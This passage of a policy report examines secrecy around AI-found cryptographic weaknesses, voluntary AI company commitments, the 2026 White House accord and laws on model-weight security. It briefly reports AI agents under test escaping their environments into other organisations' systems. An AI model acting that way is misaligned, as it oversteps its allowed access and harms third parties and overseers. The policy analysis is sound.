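The number of people who know more than this is also growing. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the government's warning was serious and that his company had been briefed. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. That risk gives cryptographers a strong reason to keep quiet, but it would not deter a spy from passing on the details.

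Rediscovery is harder to prevent than a leak. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, though they have not said that they found the same ones. If they did, two teams reached the same result within a fairly short time, and a third may soon do the same. If they found different ones, each might stay secret longer, but there are probably more left to find.

A discovery is likely to stay secret for less time when more groups are searching for it. Suppose a capable group would take four years on average to make the discovery, with the same chance of success every month. If eight such groups searched independently, the first would succeed after six months on average. How long the discovery stays secret therefore depends as much on the number of capable groups as on the difficulty of the problem, and better AI models both increase the number of capable groups and make the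 problem easier.

Anthropic and OpenAI are not fully independent in this sense. They train similar models on much of the same published mathematics, and they hire from the same small pool of researchers. The success of both companies is therefore better evidence of what another frontier developer could do than of what a university department or a criminal gang could do.

The most worrying searchers are probably foreign developers with models nearly as good. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy put the gap at seven to eight months. If model quality is the main obstacle, a Chinese developer could make a similar discovery before Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own systems. The secret would last longer if the search also required unusual computing power or extensive human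 guidance.

Secrets in cryptography used to last for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently in 1977. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that compares how pairs of slightly different messages come out when encrypted. They kept it secret after talking to the NSA, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. People did all the searching then, so these intervals of four and roughly 16 years are probably much too long as a guide to 2026.

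### The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1977 to 1989

The NSA had tried to restrain published cryptography once before. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing or presenting cryptography research might break the law on arms exports. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. That October Martin Hellman of Stanford University was due to attend a conference with two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. Stanford's lawyer thought the students would be harder to defend than a professor if the government prosecuted, so Hellman presented their papers for them, and no one was prosecuted.

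In 1978 the government used a firmer method, imposing secrecy orders on two patent applications, one for an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin and one for a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. Anyone who broke such an order could go to prison. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders within the year.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for an agreement with the researchers. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group, and in February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Its terms were:

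- authors would send the NSA their manuscripts before publication;
- the agency would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any change or delay it wanted;
- an author who disagreed could take the matter to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from names supplied by the head of the National Academy of Sciences;
- authors and journals would remain free to ignore the advice and publish.

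Davida, a member of the group, dissented and argued against any restraint on research outside government. Some authors and companies sent in their work, while others declined on principle. The agency seems to have asked for changes in only a few papers. The scheme mattered less as cryptography grew into an international academic field, because researchers abroad had no reason to consult an American intelligence agency.

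A 1989 case exposed the scheme's weakness. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had designed two new ciphers, and Xerox submitted his paper on them to the NSA. The agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, complied, but a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

The NSA has a better reason to ask for delay in 2026 than it had in the 1970s. Much of the research that worried it then was about making codes, which helped ordinary users protect themselves even if it also made eavesdropping harder. The new discoveries are about breaking codes that people already use, and publishing a practical attack before people can replace those codes could do a lot of harm.

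The procedure was better in 1981, however. Researchers could read the terms, ask for reasons and appeal to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. No published equivalent exists for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their position is also more like Xerox's than Hellman's. They want government contracts, and the NSA already reviews some of their unreleased models, so a request from the agency is harder for them to refuse than it was for a tenured professor.

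### Who gains from stopping the research

Many of the objections concern the reported pause more than the decision to withhold a particular attack. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in their joint statement for the point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) adds that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

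The best argument for a pause is that a company's findings could be stolen. OpenAI's and Anthropic's security is reportedly not strong enough to stop hackers working for a capable state, so each new attack the companies discover might end up helping the people they most want to keep it from. A pause makes sense while an enemy is more likely to steal an attack than to discover it independently, but the case for one weakens as foreign models improve. According to one of Reuters' sources, the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

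A short pause to move the work to better-protected systems seems reasonable, and the companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models. An open-ended pause is much harder to defend, because American researchers would stop looking for weaknesses while others continued.

Compulsory clearances would also shut the companies' foreign experts out of this work unless they got exemptions. The government could even classify discoveries made by some non-American cryptographers and then bar them from reading their own work, according to the Geo News story. A rule covering only practical attacks on widely used systems would affect far fewer people than one covering all sensitive cryptography.

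### A codebreaker that hears first

If the NSA received every important finding first, it could use a weakness for spying while everyone else, including Americans, remained exposed to it. Soghoian also asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. If so, it could have prevented a rushed and expensive replacement by disclosing them earlier. Only people with access to classified information can answer that question.

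Under the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Distrust of the NSA is also old. In 2014 Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious bug in the encryption software OpenSSL, for at least two years and had exploited it. The NSA denied this.

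In December 2026, the agency urged people to replace vulnerable cryptography. This is some evidence to the contrary, because the warning reduced any use the agency could make of the weaknesses itself. The agency had its own reasons, since American classified systems also need replacing, but the warning helped others too. Soghoian, a critic, called the agency the most useful source of technical information in the affair. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

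These are good reasons to consult the NSA, but not to let it decide alone how long a weakness stays secret. Companies could report each finding to the NSA and NIST's cryptographers on the same day. The government could also set a publication date and let a committee with a majority from outside the intelligence agencies extend it. The 1981 scheme similarly gave outsiders most of the seats on its appeals committee.

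### The cost of half a warning

The December announcements warned of a problem without describing it, and investors reacted before they could know whether it affected them. Bitcoin fell sharply after the warning of 2 December. Its owners spend it using signatures based on elliptic curves, but neither the government nor the companies said whether that mathematics was affected. Around the time of the joint statement on 5 December, the price rose by about 3%, from $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but it had lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. Anyone briefed on the details had an advantage over other traders.

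Replacing encryption algorithms in a hurry could do more lasting damage than a few days of volatile prices. Soghoian fears that an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, would lead to mistakes that take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories, which described a strategic priority and not an emergency. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) similarly saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

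Partial disclosure was probably better than saying nothing or publishing the attacks. Saying nothing would have kept markets calm for a while, but fewer organisations would have started to replace their systems, and a later leak could have caused a worse panic. Publishing the attacks would have ended the guessing but helped attackers. Still, the government handled partial disclosure clumsily. It could have issued one text instead of two that seemed to conflict, and said on the first day whether any attack worked on existing computers and when it expected to release more. A hospital deciding whether to replace its systems this month or next year needs that information, and an attacker would learn much less from it than from the NSA's list of methods to remove.

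## Voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Nobody has published the terms on which AI companies withheld their cryptography findings in 2026. But leading companies have twice made public promises to the White House about how they would handle their models, first in July 2023 under President Biden and again in September 2026 under President Trump. Neither set of promises is legally binding. The companies promised in 2023 to protect their model weights, though nobody was responsible for checking that they did. The 2026 promises include outside audits but do not cover weights.

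### Eight commitments on three pages

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the 16th in July 2024. The three-page document listed eight commitments, ranging from testing models before release to watermarking AI-made images.

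*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the third commitment, which was about leakage, into three duties. Companies would give access to model weights only to people whose jobs required it, keep and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and set up a "robust insider threat detection program" as strong as the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. The commitment applied only to proprietary and unreleased weights, so Meta, whose LLaMA model had leaked four months earlier, could sign and still publish the weights of later models.

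In the second commitment, companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and to set up or join a forum to develop common standards. The Frontier Model Forum began that same month, but its members did not complete their information-sharing agreement until 20 months later. Throughout that period, a company could have truthfully said it was working toward sharing information.

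The July promises covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model released by then. Read literally, they did not commit OpenAI to protecting GPT-4, one of the models most worth stealing at the time. The September version set the threshold at each company's own best model, so companies behind the frontier had duties too. The signatories intended to keep their promises until laws on the same issues took effect. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' promises.

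### Marking the sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an excerpt from the document, and applied them to 16 companies, giving 480 scores. A company got a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described. The researchers read policies, technical reports and safety frameworks, and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. If a question concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

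Two researchers marked everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the promises' vague wording and doubt about how they applied to each company.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six, which were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

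The average is somewhat inflated by the watermarking scores. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks, but eight got them automatically because they made no models that produce pictures or sound and so had nothing to watermark. Without those automatic points, the average would be about 50%.

It is also hard to tell how much the promises changed what companies did. Forum members may have scored well because they met regularly and shared guidance. But companies that already took safety seriously were probably more likely to join the Forum and to sign early, and they might have scored well without promising anything.

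Weight security had the lowest scores of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The gap comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has zero in their text and full marks in their charts. By either figure, the average company showed evidence of meeting less than one of the three duties. Palantir aside, only five companies scored anything:

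| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider-threat programme | Access limited by job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |

The scores for sharing information depended heavily on how strict each question was. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Nine got the point for sharing non-public information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing it with the government, through the testing agreements they signed in August 2024.

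### Why a zero may mean silence

A "No" in the table means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, but not on how they guarded the weights, and a detailed account of those safeguards might help a thief. If 12 of the 16 companies had run a good insider-threat programme but only one had described it in public, the researchers would have awarded one point, the same as if that company had a programme and the other 15 had none.

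Google got no point for an insider-threat programme, although court papers in the Linwei Ding case show that it monitored its staff for theft. The researchers' rules excluded this evidence because it came from prosecutors and not from Google. Google therefore scored zero at least partly because it had not disclosed the monitoring itself. But a point would not have meant much either, given how long Ding's uploads went unnoticed.

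The need for secrecy does not justify all the zeros. A company can disclose that it has an insider-threat programme, and whether outsiders have tested it, without revealing how to get round it. Wang and colleagues note that for each of the three duties, at least one company had given evidence, so others could probably disclose more at little risk. Some of the zeros hardly matter, because companies such as Salesforce had far less to lose than OpenAI if their weights were stolen. The promises were flawed because they were essentially the same for every signatory despite this difference.

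The companies' own accounts were not reliable evidence of compliance. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information, although the researchers thought the promise meant sharing something not already public. Salesforce cited a program that pays outsiders to report flaws, but did not make clear that the program covered its AI. Anthropic did better by publishing a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about them.

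### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first seven companies to make voluntary promises in 2023, did not sign. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that in the months before, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that AI agents under test had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

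The text is short. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carries most of it, each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
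2. An internal team has the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Staff keep the books, an internal team checks them, an outside firm audits them and a board committee hears the results. But in accounting, somebody else writes the rules that the auditor applies, and in the United States a separate body inspects the auditors of listed companies. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore honestly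 pass a weak filter if it worked as designed. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The internal team's power is just as important, but the accord leaves it vague. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger but could not make executives act. At the fourth of RAND's security levels, the security team can veto product decisions. The accord's signatories promised to "empower" a team, but did not promise to let it stop a release.

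### Dates for December and January

The accord itself had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the six companies met its AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had by then taken xAI's place on the list. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

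- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Outsiders can check some of this much more easily than anything in the September text, since a company has either hired an auditor or not. Other parts are weaker than the original. The second layer was meant to get faults fixed, but a team that monitors safety need not have the power to do that, and the board committee need only "aim" to meet.

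The order is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. This could work well if the auditor pushed for demanding standards, but an auditor who helps write the standards may later be reluctant to find fault with them. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Misuse is in, leakage is mostly out

The first layer directly concerns misuse, since a company that monitors whether its model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons has a better idea of which requests to block and which users to refuse. The clause about models entering other systems addresses a different danger, that a model will do damage no user asked for.

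The published terms do not mention stolen weights, dishonest employees, distillation or warnings to rivals. They mention cybersecurity as one of the areas in which companies should monitor their models, not as a duty to defend company networks. Under a narrow reading of the terms, a company could pass its audit even if its engineers kept copies of the weights on their laptops.

The gap is smaller for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, because they also signed the 2023 promises, which still nominally stand. xAI never signed them. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, so they could add weight security without a new agreement. Weight security would be a natural addition because the auditors will already be examining the companies' controls.

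Auditors of weight security, like government testers, would hold descriptions of each company's weak points. If one firm audited several of the six companies, a single break-in at that firm could expose the weak points of every company it audited, so the companies should preferably keep the most sensitive files on their own premises.

### What makes a promise hold

Whether companies keep a voluntary promise probably depends on how precise it is, whether anyone checks, what happens to a company that breaks it, and whether each company expects its rivals to comply.

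Vague wording is a problem even for a company that wants to comply. Two researchers who had studied the 2023 promises closely disagreed about nearly a quarter of the scores, and an engineer or lawyer at one of the companies would have had similar trouble. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. In 2023 there was no common scale for weight security, so "appropriately secure" may have been the best wording available. By 2026 there was such a scale, and a promise to reach SL3 by a certain date would have given an auditor something to test. The 2026 accord's "robust" controls are no more precise than the "robust" insider programme of 2023, though the December dates are an improvement.

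Checking and penalties can partly replace each other. A company that cared only about money would break a promise if doing so saved more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose that skipping a security measure saves $100 million. If an auditor would notice half the time, a penalty of just over $200 million would deter the company. If nobody checks and the broken promise has only a 5% chance of coming out some other way, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion.

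Nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept their 2023 promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The accord improves on this by adding an auditor, but the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the signatories have not promised to publish the findings or give them to the government. An audit may therefore make directors much more likely to learn about a broken promise without making anyone else much more likely to. This is still useful if the directors are conscientious, or if they fear that their successors will find the report after something has gone wrong.

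A company that broke the accord by falsely announcing an audit could face legal trouble. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. Shareholder suits are already a risk for Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, and may soon be one for Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus for a stock market listing Basu describes. But neither kind of law would do much about a company that did hire an auditor and gave it very little to examine.

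The administration can also punish a company informally, as it did Anthropic in a dispute that began over limits on military use. Such punishment is a poor way to enforce the accord, because a company could keep every safety promise and still fall out with the government.

Expectations about rivals matter because much of the benefit of a promise depends on everyone keeping it. Suppose that keeping the accord costs each of the six companies $300 million, and that each would gain $500 million from greater public trust, but only if all six comply, since one bad failure would discredit them all. If a company thinks each of its five rivals is 90% likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is about 59%. Its expected gain is then about $295 million, slightly less than the cost. A fairly small increase in confidence, to 95% for each rival, raises the chance to 77%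 and the expected gain to about $387 million, which makes the promise worth keeping.

In 2023 the companies had little basis for such confidence, because there was no public information on whether most of them guarded their weights. The 2026 accord has fewer signatories, and each will be able to see by January whether the others have hired auditors. They are also more alike than the 16 signatories of 2023, though Nvidia mainly sells chips. But Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are outside the accord, so a signatory that slows down to meet a demanding standard could still lose ground to a company that has made no such promise.

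### A start, or a substitute for law

Defenders of voluntary promises can point to their speed, which Congress rarely matches. The accord came within weeks of some of the incidents that prompted it, and just over nine weeks later it had dates attached. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the 2023 round, list other advantages. Companies can try different ways of meeting a promise, concentrate on something other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one approach in countries with different laws. This flexibility matters in AI, where a detailed rule might be out of date before it took effect. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

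Promises can also lead to law. The signatories of the accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The 2023 round offers some support for this argument, since weight security later appeared in the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers, guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. The promises may have helped to make weight security a normal expectation, although companies' own safety frameworks and RAND's work were also promoting it.

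Critics reply that such promises are unenforceable and that companies face no penalty for breaking them. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Legislators who believe the problem is under control may then see less need for a law.

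The signing gave some reason for this worry. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", but David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI again, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If Sacks's view prevails in the White House, the accord could do more to delay binding rules than to prepare for them.

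Voluntary promises can bring fast action, as their defenders argue, but less so on the harder parts. In 2023 companies quickly joined forums and published reports on their models, but they were much slower to exchange sensitive information, and most never showed that they had secured their weights. The 2026 promises have followed a similar pattern so far, setting firm deadlines for hiring but none for finding or fixing problems.

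Public reporting would be the easiest remedy. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027, two months after the minimum standards are due. Each company could name its auditor, list what the auditor examined, state whether this included the protection of weights, and give the number of serious faults found and fixed, without having to describe them. Companies would learn whether their rivals were keeping their commitments, and any company that had given its auditor almost nothing to examine would have to disclose that.

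## Security duties in law: California, the European Union and proposals in Congress

The accord of September 2026 leaves each company to decide what its auditor will check. California and the European Union both have laws on protecting model weights. California mainly requires the largest developers to publish a plan and follow it. The European Union expects particular measures, and developers there must tell the regulator if their weights are stolen. Three proposals for federal rules were before Congress in December 2026, and none had passed.

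### California: a published plan that binds its author

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a much stricter bill. An analysis for the California Legislature described its approach as "very light-touch".

The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, the practices that secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include dishonest employees, but the law does not specifically require background checks or an insider-threat programme. The framework must also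 cover catastrophic risks from models that the company uses only internally, which the White House's pre-release review may never examine. Companies must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company with a weak framework can comply by publishing and following it. The state's Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework, which is a firmer basis for a case than a broken promise to the White House. But this gives companies a reason to write as little as possible. A promise of "appropriate controls" is very hard to break, while a company that promises two approvals for every copy of its weights can be fined for a copy made with only one.

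Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this rule with an early federal draft that did not require actual harm. If a foreign agency copied a model's weights and only studied them, the developer would not have to tell California, even though this is the kind of theft other developers would most want to hear about.

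*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats California's law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It says the state still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. California must also decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027.

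### The European Union: named attackers and minimum measures

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and for the buildings and machines that hold them. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only this chapter, but both must still meet the Act's requirements for any covered model they offer in the EU.

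A signatory first sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, roughly the attackers RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. It must cover state hackers only if the company expects them, though a frontier developer would have trouble arguing that it doesn't expect them.

The company then has to meet its goal. For unreleased weights, the code's measures include:

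- a register of every device and location where the weights are stored;
- controls that block copying to unmanaged devices and raise an alert if it happens;
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the weights decrypted only into temporary memory;
- limits on which people and software can reach the weights in use, and on how fast data can come out;
- restricted access to data centres, and regular inspections for intruders or planted devices.

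To guard against insiders, the company checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could access the weights, and trains staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer robbed in March would therefore have to report the theft to the EU's AI Office, while officials in California might never learn of it.

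### New York, and what the fines are worth

New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger than California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version the legislature passed because it required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The main remaining differences are New York's shorter reporting deadline, dedicated state office and higher fine for repeat violations.

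| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and code) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days, only if the theft causes injury or death | Five days | 72 hours, only if the theft causes harm |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services |
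| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in late 2026 | In force since January | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, California's maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of sales, while the EU's would be $1.2 billion. Only the EU fine could change a decision about a security programme that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Commission may be reluctant to fine an American company anything near that amount, since doing so could start a trade dispute, and by December it had held the power to impose fines for only four months. The state laws probably depend more on embarrassment than on fines. California also protects employees who report violations,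 which matters because staff may be the only people who know that a company is ignoring its own plan.

### What other industries' rules achieved

Compulsory security has a much longer history in other American industries. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared the rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They counted seven sets of rules, although their overview lists eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

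Few of the study's interviewees worked at AI developers, and the change of administration made some federal officials reluctant to take part. There was also too little public data on security performance to show which rules gave the best protection. The study is therefore better evidence about how to make companies comply than about whether compliance stops a determined attacker.

Its clearest finding is that companies' own assurances are unreliable. The US health department at first relied largely on healthcare organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department similarly let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication. It now requires outside assessments for many contracts.

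The electricity industry had voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. SB 53 shares some of the weakness of the early health rules, because no one has to inspect a developer's security before something goes wrong.

### Inspecting a chemical plant

The rules for chemical plants are a useful comparison for AI because a theft or act of sabotage could hurt many people outside the company. Mitch and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran a programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which worked in stages:

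1. A facility holding more than a set quantity of a listed chemical reported it to the department.
2. If officials judged the site high-risk, they placed it in one of four tiers.
3. The facility assessed its weak points and wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards, such as deterring theft and protecting computer systems. It could choose its own methods.
4. Inspectors visited before the department approved the plan, and returned later to check that the facility was following it.
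5. A facility that fell short got a chance to correct the problem. If it did not, the department could fine it, originally up to $25,000 a day, or order it to stop operating.

Much of this procedure would suit AI developers. A company that only trains models needs different protection from one that also serves millions of customers, just as a college laboratory needs different protection from a chemical factory. The inspectors had around 3,200 high-risk sites to cover, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could know each of them well. Inspectors could also help developers interpret a standard, as they did for chemical plants.

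Fines of $25,000 a day would not deter a frontier developer, which could easily pay the $9 million or so that a year of defiance would cost. The power to stop operations would be much more effective, because a company competing closely with others could lose more from a month's halt in training than from any fine in the state laws.

The danger is also harder to measure for AI, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, while a tonne of chlorine is as dangerous as it was ten years ago. Theft is harder to detect too. A chemical plant can count its barrels to see whether any are missing, but a developer still has its weights after a thief has copied them. AI inspectors would therefore have to spend more time checking access records and testing the system by attacking it themselves.

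The programme also shows how a security law can fail after it has passed. In 2020, government auditors reported that the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade. In July 2023, Congress let the programme's legal authority expire, and inspections stopped even though the chemicals were no less dangerous.

### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these lessons to design four approaches to AI security. The ratings in the table are their own judgements.

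| Approach | Who has to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal agencies as customers | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

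The first regulatory model would need an act of Congress. A strengthened version of CAISI, the US testing office, would sort developers by the computing power used in training, with the strictest duties above 10²⁶ operations. Developers would report thefts and other serious breaches within 72 hours, and teams from the NSA or CISA could attack the most important systems to test them. A developer that failed would typically get 30 days to fix a critical fault. After that, fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million and rise by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion would reach its $800 million cap after 158 days.

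Even this model aims for roughly SL3 to SL4, so it would not promise to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

The second approach could start sooner, since the White House could write the requirement into federal purchasing rules without a new law. It would also close a gap in the approval scheme for cloud services, which already lets federal agencies use some frontier models but does not apply the full set of security controls to the places where developers build them. However, a developer could avoid the requirement by giving up federal customers. The existing scheme also became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services.

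An industry consortium worked for payment card security partly because a shop that cannot take cards loses customers. The Frontier Model Forum has no comparable leverage over its members. It could expel a company that neglected security, but the company would keep its customers and might welcome the savings.

The fourth model is closest to American practice in 2026. The government would help to write standards, share intelligence, and offer developers its attack teams and staff-vetting programmes. This help would be useful under any of the four models, so it can begin before Congress chooses one. But with help alone, a developer could still refuse the test it is most likely to fail. If stolen weights could contribute to mass casualties, only the model with enforced standards is adequate to the danger.

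### Three proposals in Congress

Two introduced bills and one discussion draft were before Congress in December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ mainly in who tests the models and what a company must do before releasing one.

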